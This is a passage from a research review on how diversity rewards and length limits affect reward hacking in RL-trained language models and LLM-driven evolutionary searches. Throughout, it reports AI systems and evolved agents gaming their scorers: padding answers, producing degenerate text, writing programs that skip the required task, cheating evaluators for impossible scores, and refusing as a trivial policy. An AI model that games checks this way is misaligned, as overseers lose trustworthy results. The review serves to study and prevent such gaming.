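Yu and colleagues describe the increasing length of R-Zero's questions as reward hacking, in which verbosity makes questions seem more diverse or more difficult. Neither reward included the word-pair score, so raising it did not directly increase the challenger's reward. Difficulty is a more likely explanation than diversity, because the challenger received a higher reward for questions that the solver got wrong about half the time. The questions did become harder for a fixed model to answer, though Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly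 to the questions' length.

R-Few's main addition is a small set of human-written questions. The challenger receives zero to five of them each time it writes, and the solver also trains on some. This suggests that a few examples of real work can keep a model doing the task better than a rule against repetition can. But R-Few also gives the challenger some initial training in the required format and selects questions of medium difficulty for the solver, so the examples may not account for the whole effect.

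### Different kinds of nonsense

Measuring differences in meaning instead of wording should stop a model from scoring well by rewording the same text. The usual method is to measure the distance between the texts' embeddings. But two poor texts can also be far apart in meaning.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models talk to each other for hundreds of rounds without a set task. The conversations kept using new words but explored a narrow range of meanings. Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to widen that range, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and random disturbances. One method used reinforcement learning to reward replies that were far in meaning from the recent conversation, the start of the conversation, and what the other agents were writing.

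This training was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance in meaning between separate conversations. In the transcripts, each conversation had degenerated into a repetitive and often nonsensical sequence of words, and the conversations were far apart because these sequences differed. The training did not reliably increase diversity within conversations.

Evolving agents on separate islands could hide the same problem. If all the agents on an island repeat one meaningless phrase, and the phrase differs from island to island, diversity measured between islands will be high even though no agent is useful. Also comparing agents within each island would expose the problem.

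Counting different words would also have helped, because vocabulary in the trained conversations stopped growing early, an obvious sign of repetition. But word counts fail in other cases. When Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, one model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold. The distance in meaning between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, apparently because embedding models represent random strings of words similarly. Each measure would have detected a failure that the other did not, which is a reason to monitor both.

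A model can also raise a diversity score without writing in more styles. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained models to write varied stories from the same prompt, using a reward that encourages a mix of genres, tones, styles and character names within each group of ten stories. In one test they instead rewarded the distance between embeddings. The average distance rose from 0.125 to 0.230, slightly above the 0.226 that their own reward achieved. But each group of stories still covered only 54 per cent of the available styles, the same as before training, compared with 80 per cent under their own reward.

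An earlier method, DDPO, had the greatest embedding distance, 0.236, but only 1.7 per cent of its stories were complete. A limit of 700 tokens per story may explain some of this, because DDPO learns from human-written stories and might have learned to produce longer ones. Still, human readers gave its stories an average of 1.8 out of 5 for quality, against 4.0 for those from Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's method. They also rated DDPO's stories as less diverse, at 2.95 against 3.87, despite the greater embedding distance. Readers may have been reluctant to call bad stories varied, but a useful diversity measure should similarly give bad stories little credit for variety.

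### Paying for diversity only when the answer is right

The best-supported fix is to give the diversity bonus only to answers that pass a quality test. Hu and colleagues compared four versions of their bonus on math problems, where a program can check the final answer.

| Who received the bonus | Effect on length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | Exploded | Severely reduced |
| Wrong answers only | Exploded | Severely reduced |
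| All answers, with a length penalty | Stayed under control | Still poor |
| Correct answers only | No explosion | Best of the four |

The third version is the most relevant to combining diversity penalties with length limits. The length penalty stopped the runaway answers, but accuracy remained poor. The model still earned a bonus for answers that were different and wrong, and it no longer needed long answers to earn it. Someone who monitored only length would have believed the problem was solved.

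GRPO's arithmetic explains why a bonus for wrong answers is so harmful. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. Without a diversity bonus, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a bonus, the rewards differ only because of diversity, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the bonus weight, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. Making the bonus smaller therefore doesn't stop the model from learning to give different answers instead of correct ones on the hardest problems.

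Evolutionary searches that use tournaments or rankings have the same weakness. If all agents fail and score 0, even a tiny diversity bonus or length penalty determines which of them reproduce, as the length penalty does among the parity programs that score exactly one half.

The practical safeguard in this setting is the rule that wrong answers earn no diversity bonus, because a theorem from Hu and colleagues gives no protection here. The theorem states that adding their bonus, at any constant weight, leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof defines the bonus as a series of changes in diversity as the answer grows. Such changes often cancel out over a whole task, but here they add up to the diversity of the finished answer, apart from a discount for length. If the discount is negligible and the weight is 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct answer with a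 diversity of 0.1 earns 1.2.

That safeguard has a drawback on deceptive tasks. In the maze experiments, a novelty bonus restricted to successful robots would have given the search no guidance until the first success. Similarly, if all eight answers are wrong, the restricted bonus cannot encourage the model to try something new. The bonus works best when the model already succeeds sometimes and the aim is to stop it from settling on a single method.

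### How strict the quality test has to be

Mathematical answers can be tested strictly because they are either right or wrong. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had to judge stories, so they checked whether each story follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no remarks such as "Here is your story". The quality score is the share of these three checks passed, and a story needs a score of at least two-thirds to earn the diversity reward, which is worth up to 1 point.

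A complete story without stray remarks can meet this threshold even if it ignores the prompt, because it still passes two of the three checks. With full marks for diversity, it would earn 0.67 + 1 = 1.67. A story that passes all three checks but has a diversity score of 0.5 would earn 1.5. The rules could thus rank an irrelevant story above a relevant one, which allows an agent that gives the same answer to every prompt to survive.

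The model made little use of this gap. After training, 98.1 per cent of its stories followed the prompt, compared with 99.7 per cent for the original model. Following a prompt is easy for a language model, so there was little to gain by ignoring it. The same gap would be more dangerous where the task is hard, as it is for the support agents. It would be safer to require agents to do the task, whatever their results on other checks.

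The quality test also has to reject the trivial policy. If the support company's grader passes refusals, a bonus for diversity among "correct" answers goes to agents that refuse in unusual ways. Limiting the bonus to answers that pass the test prevents it from adding a new way to game the score, but doesn't fix any flaw the score already has.

### Capping what counts as diverse

A model can game a bonus even among good answers if it can raise the bonus without limit. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found this with character names and other named entities. For each name in a story, they calculated the share of the other nine stories that also used it. They averaged this overlap across the story's names, subtracted the average from 1, and raised the result to the fifth power.

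Averaging the overlap across a story's names made the reward easy to inflate. Suppose a story has only two names, and both appear in all nine other stories, so its average overlap is 1 and its reward is 0. If the model keeps both names and adds eight that no other story uses, the average overlap drops to 0.2 and the reward rises to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

The repair limits how many names count in the calculation, using the number that the original model would normally include. If that number is four, the two stock names now give an overlap of 2/4, however many extras the model adds. The reward is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested this cap against three other versions:

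| Version of the name reward | Different names per group of ten stories | Repeated names per group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28 | 4.7 |
| No cap | 62 | 2.8 |
| No cap, with a penalty for an unusual number of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Total overlap instead of average overlap | 21 | 2.1 |
| Capped | 26 | 1.5 |

Without a cap, the model more than doubled the number of names. The penalty for unusual numbers of names reduced this increase but did not prevent it. Under a measure of total overlap, extra names could no longer dilute the repeated ones, and the model used fewer names than before. The cap kept the number close to normal and left the fewest repetitions.

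Hu and colleagues use a different kind of cap, which limits the whole diversity bonus, and they gradually reduce the bonus's weight during training. Both precautions are sensible, but the four versions they compared differed only in who received the bonus and whether a length penalty applied, so the comparison doesn't show how much either precaution contributed. GRPO's arithmetic suggests that reducing the weight would do little by itself for groups in which every answer is wrong, unless the weight reached zero.

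### Holding length steady

Diversity rewards can make text longer or shorter. Hu and colleagues rewarded new wording and formulas, and answers grew longer. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names, which a single paragraph can convey. They expected training to favour shorter stories, so they added a length penalty, and they report that it kept stories about as long as the original model's. They also gave the lowest possible reward to any text under 50 words, so the model could not score well by ending a story after a few sentences.

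An upper length limit alone would have been the wrong constraint for these stories, and a minimum would have been wrong for Hu and colleagues' mathematics answers. The designer has to know whether the diversity reward makes outputs longer or shorter, or else keep length from moving far from a normal value in either direction. The failure of Hu and colleagues' length penalty shows that a length constraint can only supplement a quality test.

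Another option is to leave length unrestricted and measure diversity over a fixed amount of text. In one analysis, Kong and colleagues compared blocks of exactly 16 tokens from early and late in each conversation, so a conversation could not look more diverse simply because it contained more text. This method suits monitoring well and would have been a good check on R-Zero's apparent recovery.

Measuring diversity on only the start of each answer has worked less well as a reward. Hu and colleagues tried calculating their diversity bonus from only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, so that padding beyond that point could not directly increase it. Performance was worse than when they used the whole answer, and it improved as the measured portion grew. Two solutions may not differ until well into the working, so a bonus that covers only the opening rewards different beginnings more than different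 methods.

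## What has happened when language-model agents were evolved under these pressures?

The training studies show how easily a single model can satisfy a length or diversity rule, but not whether that behaviour would spread through a population. Testing that requires evolutionary searches built on language models. Most such systems have some way of keeping candidates different, and a few also limit length. Their developers usually measure only how well the best candidate performs, so much of the evidence about gaming comes from later audits of finished runs.

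### Evolving rules for six agents

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved "constitutions", short lists of written rules that six language-model agents follow in a simulated world. The world is a grid of 36 squares. For 40 turns, two teams of three agents gather wood, stone and gems for building projects, and every ten turns an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. An agent can do one thing per turn, such as move, gather, deposit, attack or send a message. The fitness of a constitution is

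score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed a third and the score cannot exceed 0.6.

Six agents that rested for all 40 turns would score 0.1, because two would survive and nobody would fight. The search started from a constitution that told agents to attack and hoard, which scored 0, so resting would have been an improvement. But it would not have been a local optimum. Each percentage point of productivity adds 0.005, so a constitution that got agents to do a little work without fighting would score higher.

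Kumar and colleagues ran the search with OpenEvolve, using either one population or three islands that exchanged their best fifth every five iterations.

| Run | Islands | Iterations | Simulations | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 180 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 66 | 0.530 |

Run 3 got stuck on constitutions that led agents to spend 65 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts instead of work. Kumar and colleagues conclude that islands help a search escape such local optima, but five runs are too few to show this. Even if islands made no difference, two runs picked at random from the five would do at least as well as the two island runs one time in five.

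Run 4 also had a larger budget, with three times as many simulations as any single-island run. The simulation counts in the table follow from the published pseudocode, in which each island produces one new constitution per iteration and the search simulates each constitution twice. The paper's estimate of about 180 simulations per run agrees with this. It is fairer to compare run 4 with the best of the three single-island runs, since those three used 180 simulations in total. The best one reached 0.536, not far below run 4's 0.577. The average for run 4's winner fell to 0.556 over ten simulations, though the single-island winner's average might have fallen too.

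Run 5 cost about as much as a single-island run and beat two of the three single-island runs, but migration may not have contributed to this result. The settings stop a search after ten iterations without improvement, and run 5 stopped at iteration 11, which suggests that its best constitution appeared in the first iteration, before the islands had exchanged any members. However, run 3 continued for 23 iterations after its best result, so the stopping rule cannot have worked the same way in every run. An appendix also lists run 1's score as 0.18 instead of 0.364, which adds to the uncertainty. The same appendix describes an early attempt with five islands that exchanged half their members and converged prematurely, as one would expect if islands help only while they stay separate.

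OpenEvolve also kept the constitutions in a MAP-Elites grid, but its two axes were the number of rules and the score. Two five-rule constitutions that both scored 0.25 would share a cell even if one made agents talk constantly and the other made them hoard. Adding a redundant sixth rule to the talkative one would put it in a separate cell. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of protecting agents that behave differently.

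### Near-silence that was not inaction

The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needs, and the sixth allows broadcasts only from a square with at least two needed resources. Kumar and colleagues compared this constitution with one based on the principle that AI should be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Share of actions | Productive | Messages and gifts | Idle | Aggressive |
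|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 24.8% | 62.2% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Evolved | 84.1% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 0% |

When the overseer removes agents on schedule, a simulation has 180 actions in all. Messages and gifts fell from about 112 per simulation to one or two. The share of idle actions hardly changed, because the agents had replaced talking with gathering, carrying and depositing. Someone monitoring only the volume of text would have wrongly suspected that the agents had stopped doing anything.

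An agent could do only one thing per turn, so each message used a turn it could have spent working. This limit, rather than a length rule, discouraged messages. An agent can avoid a per-word penalty by doing nothing, but here silence raised the score only if the agent used the turn productively. The search also had a hint, since the prompt used to generate improved constitutions included the question of whether agents were wasting turns.

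The agents' constitutions grew from three rules to seven while their messages almost disappeared. A three-rule cap would have excluded the winning constitution, so a limit on the prompt could have prevented a large drop in output.

The winner's reported productivity of 91 per cent is harder to accept. The two projects need 300 units of material, and under the published rules agents gather one unit per action, so they could not collect about 270 units in 180 actions. Either they gathered more than one unit at a time or the productivity measure uses a different scale. Neither explanation would change the shares of actions.

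### A constant answer that stopped working

In a follow-up, *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared evolved constitutions with rules that agents proposed and voted on during play. One setting was a public goods game in which each of six agents receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the agents. The researchers evolved a constitution with a multiplier of 1.5, then tested it with lower ones.

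| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved constitution requires agents to contribute all ten tokens every round and to punish those that do not. When the multiplier was 0.75, every token in the pool lost value, but the agents kept contributing and the evolved constitution went from best to worst. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapted to it.

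The rule "Contribute ten tokens" is closer to a trivial policy than near-silence is, because it prescribes the same action whatever the agent observes. It still worked well in the game in which it evolved, where ignoring the multiplier did no harm because the multiplier never changed. Scoring each constitution under several multipliers would have revealed this weakness. A diversity penalty would not have, and neither would a length limit, since the rule is already very short.

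### A token penalty in the fitness function

Few systems that evolve language-model agents include length directly in fitness. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes one that does. The system writes strategies for decisions that affect several groups, such as where to put new infrastructure. Simulated members of each group rank the strategies, and each strategy earns points based on its rankings. Strategies that exceed a length budget then lose points, while those under the budget are not penalised for length.

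Because the length budget multiplies the score, it gives some protection against trivial strategies. A strategy that every group ranks last scores zero, and being short cannot raise that. But the published formula sets no lower limit on the multiplier, so it becomes negative for very long strategies. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, this happens at more than three times the target length. Beyond that point, a strategy the groups like scores worse than an equally long one they dislike, and both score worse than an empty strategy.

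Tanugula and colleagues tested the penalty with an ablation, running the full system and a version without the penalty on 30 invented scenarios. Language-model judges scored the results out of 50. The full system averaged 29.4 and the version without the penalty 27.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 1.7 to 2.7 points, so the penalty, or something that changed along with it, probably helped on these scenarios.

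It is less clear whether the strategies got shorter. Tanugula and colleagues say that the penalty reduces verbosity, but they report no lengths, and the version with the penalty cost more per task (1.6 cents against 1.1). The judges rated qualities such as coverage, feasibility and clarity, but did not check whether a strategy had won its points by gaming the simulated rankings. The result is therefore evidence only about quality.

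### What current systems count as different

Systems that evolve code or prompts differ mainly in what gives a candidate a protected place.

| System | What keeps candidates different |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Islands and a MAP-Elites grid |
| OpenEvolve | Islands, each with a grid based on program length and similarity of code |
| ShinkaEvolve | Islands, and rejection of code too similar to existing programs |
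| PACEvolve | Distinct ideas, backtracking when progress stalls, and islands |
| GEPA | A place for each prompt that does best on at least one example |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An archive of agents, with a preference for parents that have few children |

GEPA evolves prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that edit their own code. GEPA's mechanism would suit the support company best of these, because an honest prompt could survive by answering a question on which refusing counts as an error, even if a prompt that refuses scored higher on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine's preference and the similar bonus in *Hyperagents* spread reproduction among parents without checking whether they behave alike.

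To maintain diversity, OpenEvolve's grid takes the unusual approach of reserving separate places for programs of different lengths, rather than penalising long ones. A very short program therefore competes mainly with other short ones. This protects trivial programs, much as making size a second objective does in genetic programming.

The system in *PACEvolve* works on ideas instead of code. A language model compares each new idea with those already in memory and either adds it or treats it as a refinement of an existing one. When the number of ideas reaches a cap, the model discards the least promising, and a permanent record of failures keeps the search from repeating them. The cap limits how much the model reads before proposing a program, but it doesn't limit the program's length.

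The developers added these parts one at a time and measured the effect on prediction error in a formula-fitting task, with ten runs per version. They did not measure gaming. Gaming was a known problem in speeding up code for graphics processors, so they modified the benchmark's scripts to close loopholes before starting that search.

PACEvolve's islands might even help a cheating program spread. When progress on an island stalls, the system either returns to an earlier state or borrows from another island, preferring islands that have come closer to the target score. A program that reached the target by cheating would therefore make its island the preferred source.

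### Trivial programs in diverse populations

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a direct test, though the researchers did not design it as one. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and for long texts this store takes up a lot of memory. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which entries to keep, and scored each program by the model's accuracy on a long-text benchmark after the program had discarded most of the store.

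One trivial policy is to keep everything, which leaves accuracy as high as it was without compression but compresses nothing. In one set of four runs, two ended with programs that did this and scored 95.6. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing selection step and retested both programs on the full benchmark. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best policy.

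A longer search used 12 islands and 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, its best program was an honest one that scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264, the highest-scoring program was one that kept everything, with a score of 95.6, and the search had not retained the honest program.

The grid's two axes may explain why diversity did not help. An edit of a few characters turned an honest program into one that kept everything, and such a small edit barely changes a program's length or its position in an embedding space. The two versions would therefore usually fall into the same cell, where the higher score wins. A descriptor based on behaviour, such as the share of entries kept, would have separated them, as would any check on that share.

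To repair this, Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator so that, for programs that select individual tokens, it rejects any output that does not contain exactly the permitted number of entries. This length constraint is well chosen because the number of entries kept is part of the task. A limit on program length would not have helped, since deleting the selection step made the program slightly shorter.

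These runs show that islands and a grid are not enough to keep out a trivial policy. We can't tell whether diversity made it less common without matching runs that had less diversity.

A much larger audit gives some idea of how often trivial programs win. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs covering five tasks and three search methods: OpenEvolve with islands and an archive; AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes; and EvoX, which evolves its own selection rule. Where possible, they rechecked the best program from each run.

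| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Serving requests to a language model | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Scheduling transactions | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | No failure found | 0 of 120 |
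| Placing points in a triangle | No failure found | 0 of 120 |

The server that answers 2 per cent of requests closely resembles the support agent that refuses. Programs like this server ranked first in 18 per cent of the runs on the server task, and without a check, each of the three search methods would have returned one as its best result.

Failures were rarer in transaction scheduling, but a single failure can still determine the result when a team runs a search many times and keeps the highest score. At a rate of 3 failures in 120 runs, a batch of 40 runs has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. The winning program appeared to be five times as good as the baseline. After the audit, the evolutionary method that produced it was about 2 per cent better than asking the model for many separate programs.

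In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all had different text but used the same exploit. A diversity measure that compared code could have counted them as 69 varieties, just as a descriptor that records wording can count differently worded refusals as distinct.

None of the three scheduling failures came from EvoX. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because three failures scattered at random over the 120 runs would miss its 40 runs 29 per cent of the time. The scorer probably matters more than the search method, since the circle and triangle tasks, whose evaluators validated the output themselves, had no failures in 240 runs. Changing the language model also matters. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they checked had placed every transaction.

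### Checking for gaming directly

Builders who want to stop gaming usually change the evaluator or inspect the candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the second approach in Vesper, a harness in which coding agents improve programs. After each program is scored, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents.

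The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the search with and without the check, running each condition twice with the same limit of 40 million tokens. Every condition used five islands. In some, agents could also look up the history of earlier attempts.

| Model | History available | Programs flagged | Best valid score with check | Best valid score without |
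|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the check, the stronger model's highest raw scores exceeded ten billion. Such scores are impossible because the circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88. Cheating solutions ranked first even though the population was divided into five islands.

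The check removed cheats from the parent pool but did not lead to better honest programs. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved results with the stronger model, but their figures show a tie in one comparison and a slightly lower score in the other. The check also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The check may have brought no benefit because the stronger model found excellent honest solutions early, after about a tenth of the budget, and cheats that took over later could not lower a best score already on record. On a harder task, where honest programs need a long time to improve, losing the parent pool to cheats would probably do more damage.

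With only two runs per condition, these differences in score may be due to chance. The flagged percentages include only what a weaker model detected, and nobody measured how many cheats it missed. To compare the unchecked runs fairly, Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3, a one-line rule that removed the most extreme cases.

What the model could access may matter as much as who checks its work. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the stronger model in OpenEvolve with the same island settings, and none of the 1,510 programs in each run got an impossible score. In OpenEvolve, the model only writes a piece of code, while the agents in Vesper can read and change files, run tests and study the evaluation code.

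Restricting edits is a kind of size limit for code. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that gaming was more frequent and subtler when a model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only propose limited changes. The paper recommends restricting edits and removing code that does not need to evolve. The useful part is probably the limit on where the model can edit, rather than on how much. In the experiment by Poudel and colleagues, a tiny edit was enough to create a cheat because it fell outside the region the model was supposed to change, and OpenEvolve did not enforce the boundary.

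Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives AlphaEvolve users similar advice. It suggests checking that code outside the editable region is unchanged, hiding the scoring logic from the model, running each program twice, and testing winners on data the search has not used. It does not mention diversity or length limits as remedies.

The guidance warns that a search may ignore a penalty if breaking the rule raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. It recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions breaking the rule are invalid. Raising a length penalty too far, however, can make refusal the best policy. Suppose an honest answer of 200 words scores 0.8, padding it to 400 words raises the score to 0.85, and a refusal of a few words scores 0.5. The honest answer then scores highest only if the penalty is between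 0.025 and about 0.15 per hundred words. Below that range the padded answer wins, and above it the refusal does.

Checking an experiment's set-up beforehand does not prevent all gaming. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Before each experiment, a critique agent scanned the set-up for known ways to game the score. It caught common problems, but new ones often appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users typically ran a short trial, looked at what the programs were doing, and started again with a better scorer. The study did not count the cases, so its results don't establish how much the critique agent helped. AlphaEvolve already combines islands with MAP-Elites, but these users still had to find and close loopholes themselves.

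Other teams also changed the judge or the metric when they found gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites search for weaknesses in a language model. The search ended up fooling its own scoring model, so the researchers replaced that scorer with a judge that compared responses. In *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolved algorithms for cosmology, a better metric effectively eliminated gaming, while its developers credit diversity with helping the search escape local optima.

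### The missing comparison

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that evolved language-model agents with neither defence, with each one alone and with both, then measured how often the winners cheated, though a single search could have missed one. That comparison is needed to learn whether these defences prevent gaming.

Lark comes closest to combining the two defences. Besides testing it without the token penalty, Tanugula and colleagues tested a version without mutation or the step that copies good strategies and specialises the copies for particular groups. That version scored 25.9, against 29.4 for the full system. But specialising copies is not a diversity penalty, no version removed only the token penalty and the copying step, and the judges measured quality rather than gaming.

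Such an experiment would need many more runs than most studies of evolved agents have used. In the request-serving task, 18 per cent of runs ended with a program that failed the check. Researchers would need about 220 runs with a defence and 220 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The same 440 runs could test both defences, with 110 in each of the four groups, as long as the effect of one does not depend on the other. Kumar and colleagues had five runs in total, and Ishibashi and colleagues had two per condition.

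The groups would also need equal token budgets. Oved and colleagues found that one new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, so giving each group the same number of programs could give one group far more computation. On the request-serving task, a run of OpenEvolve used about 3.3 million tokens. At that rate, the 440 runs would take roughly 1.4 billion tokens, about half of what the audit's 600 runs used.

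## What do these constraints cost in genuine performance?

The missing experiment would also have to measure the drawbacks of each defence, because a search can avoid trivial policies and still return a poor agent. A diversity penalty adds computation and sometimes lowers accuracy, while a length limit mostly lowers accuracy on hard tasks.

### Evaluations spent on weaker behaviours

A search that protects many behaviours spends part of its budget on agents that nobody will deploy. MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from its occupied cells, so if 400 cells are full, the best agent supplies one parent in 400. In 20,000 evaluations, the search would try to improve that agent about 50 times. (The other evaluations are not all wasted, since the offspring of a weaker agent can overtake the best one.)

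Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024), in *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, measured the effect on simulated robots. They compared MAP-Elites with an evolution strategy, which tests random variations around one set of parameters and moves towards those that score highest, ignoring behaviour. They also tested their own compromise, JEDi. It fits a statistical model that predicts which behaviours could reach high fitness, then runs an evolution strategy near each promising one. In those runs, an agent's score is

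α × closeness to the target behaviour + (1 − α) × fitness

with both parts scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the median, over repeated runs, of the best fitness each method reached.

| Task | Evolution strategy | MAP-Elites | JEDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze B | −319 | −202 | −177 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,239 | 1,927 | 3,186 |
| Walker2D (walking) | 3,967 | 2,114 | 4,353 |

In the maze, a score above −250 means the robot reached the target, and the score is then minus the number of steps it took. The evolution strategy typically got stuck, as fitness search does in other deceptive mazes. On Walker2D, however, MAP-Elites scored little more than half as much as the evolution strategy.

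Diversity may not account for the whole gap. The random mutations in MAP-Elites work poorly on networks as large as the robots'. But CMA-ME, which fills the same kind of grid using an evolution strategy to generate candidates, scored only 2,159, so a better way of generating candidates did not close the gap. The effect on performance is also hard to predict. MAP-Elites beat the evolution strategy on HalfCheetah, even though that task has no maze walls to get stuck behind.

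The timing of the diversity pressure matters too. MAP-Elites found the maze targets sooner than JEDi but then had trouble shortening the route. One version of JEDi lowers the weight α from 0.8 to 0 during the run, so that it explores first and then optimises fitness alone. It did better than a fixed weight on three of the four mazes. Like turning off fitness sharing for the soccer players, this is safe only when the fitness score rewards the intended behaviour.

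### When one behaviour is right

A diversity penalty applies to honest and trivial policies alike. With λ = 1, the subtractive penalty settles at 65 refusers scoring 0.9 and 35 honest agents scoring 0.6. Suppose the company repairs its grader, so that agents that look up a customer's order before answering score 0.9 and agents that guess score 0.6. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the penalty now preserves 35 guessers in every hundred agents, and average accuracy is about 0.80 instead of 0.90.

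The company can still deploy one of the better agents, so it uses more computation but doesn't lose quality. It can't avoid the loss of quality this way with a single model trained to vary its answers, because customers receive those varied answers. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) found a similar drawback to diversity in teams of agents that learn together. On tasks that suit identical behaviour, teams held to a low level of diversity learned faster than teams free to differ.

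How much performance a model loses seems to depend on how many right answers exist. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), Gai, Zeng and colleagues trained models with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers, right or wrong. They measured how the bonus changed the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

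| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and there are often many solutions. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so they can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. When a problem has only one or two solutions, most of the extra variety must be wrong answers. The losses are also notable because a varied model should benefit from having eight attempts.

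Gai and colleagues avoided the loss by rewarding unusual answers only when they are correct and penalising unusual wrong answers more than common wrong ones. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, their method raised accuracy on a single attempt by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a diversity bonus works best when only correct answers can earn it.

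The choice of descriptor and formula also affects how much performance is lost. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. They gave extra credit to attempts that differed from others at the same task. One descriptor recorded the types of action and another the places visited. They combined each with two formulas, one based on the average distance between attempts and the other on a determinant, as in Trident.

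| Reward for diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.6% |
| Action types, average distance | 86.8% |
| Action types, determinant | 91.6% |
| Places visited, average distance | 90.5% |
| Places visited, determinant | 87.8% |

The performance loss ranged from nothing to almost five points. The variant with no loss more than doubled its own measure of diversity. Neither formula consistently caused a smaller loss, so a designer would have to test the combination instead of relying on a general rule.

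### Average against best of many

Diversity can lower the average score per attempt while raising the best result over several attempts. Suppose one agent answers the same 60 per cent of questions correctly however often it tries, and another has an independent 30 per cent chance on every question at every attempt. On a single attempt, the first scores twice as high on average. With three attempts per question, the second solves 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and with ten it solves about 97 per cent, while the first stays at 60.

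An agent can therefore have a high average score even though it has stopped trying alternatives. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on each attempt and reads them before the next. In a small maze with 20 attempts, Reflexion settled on a route to a 40-point reward and never found the 80-point one. An agent without memory occasionally found it. The two agents also played three text adventure games, 50 times each. In most of the games, Reflexion had the higher average but the lower maximum.

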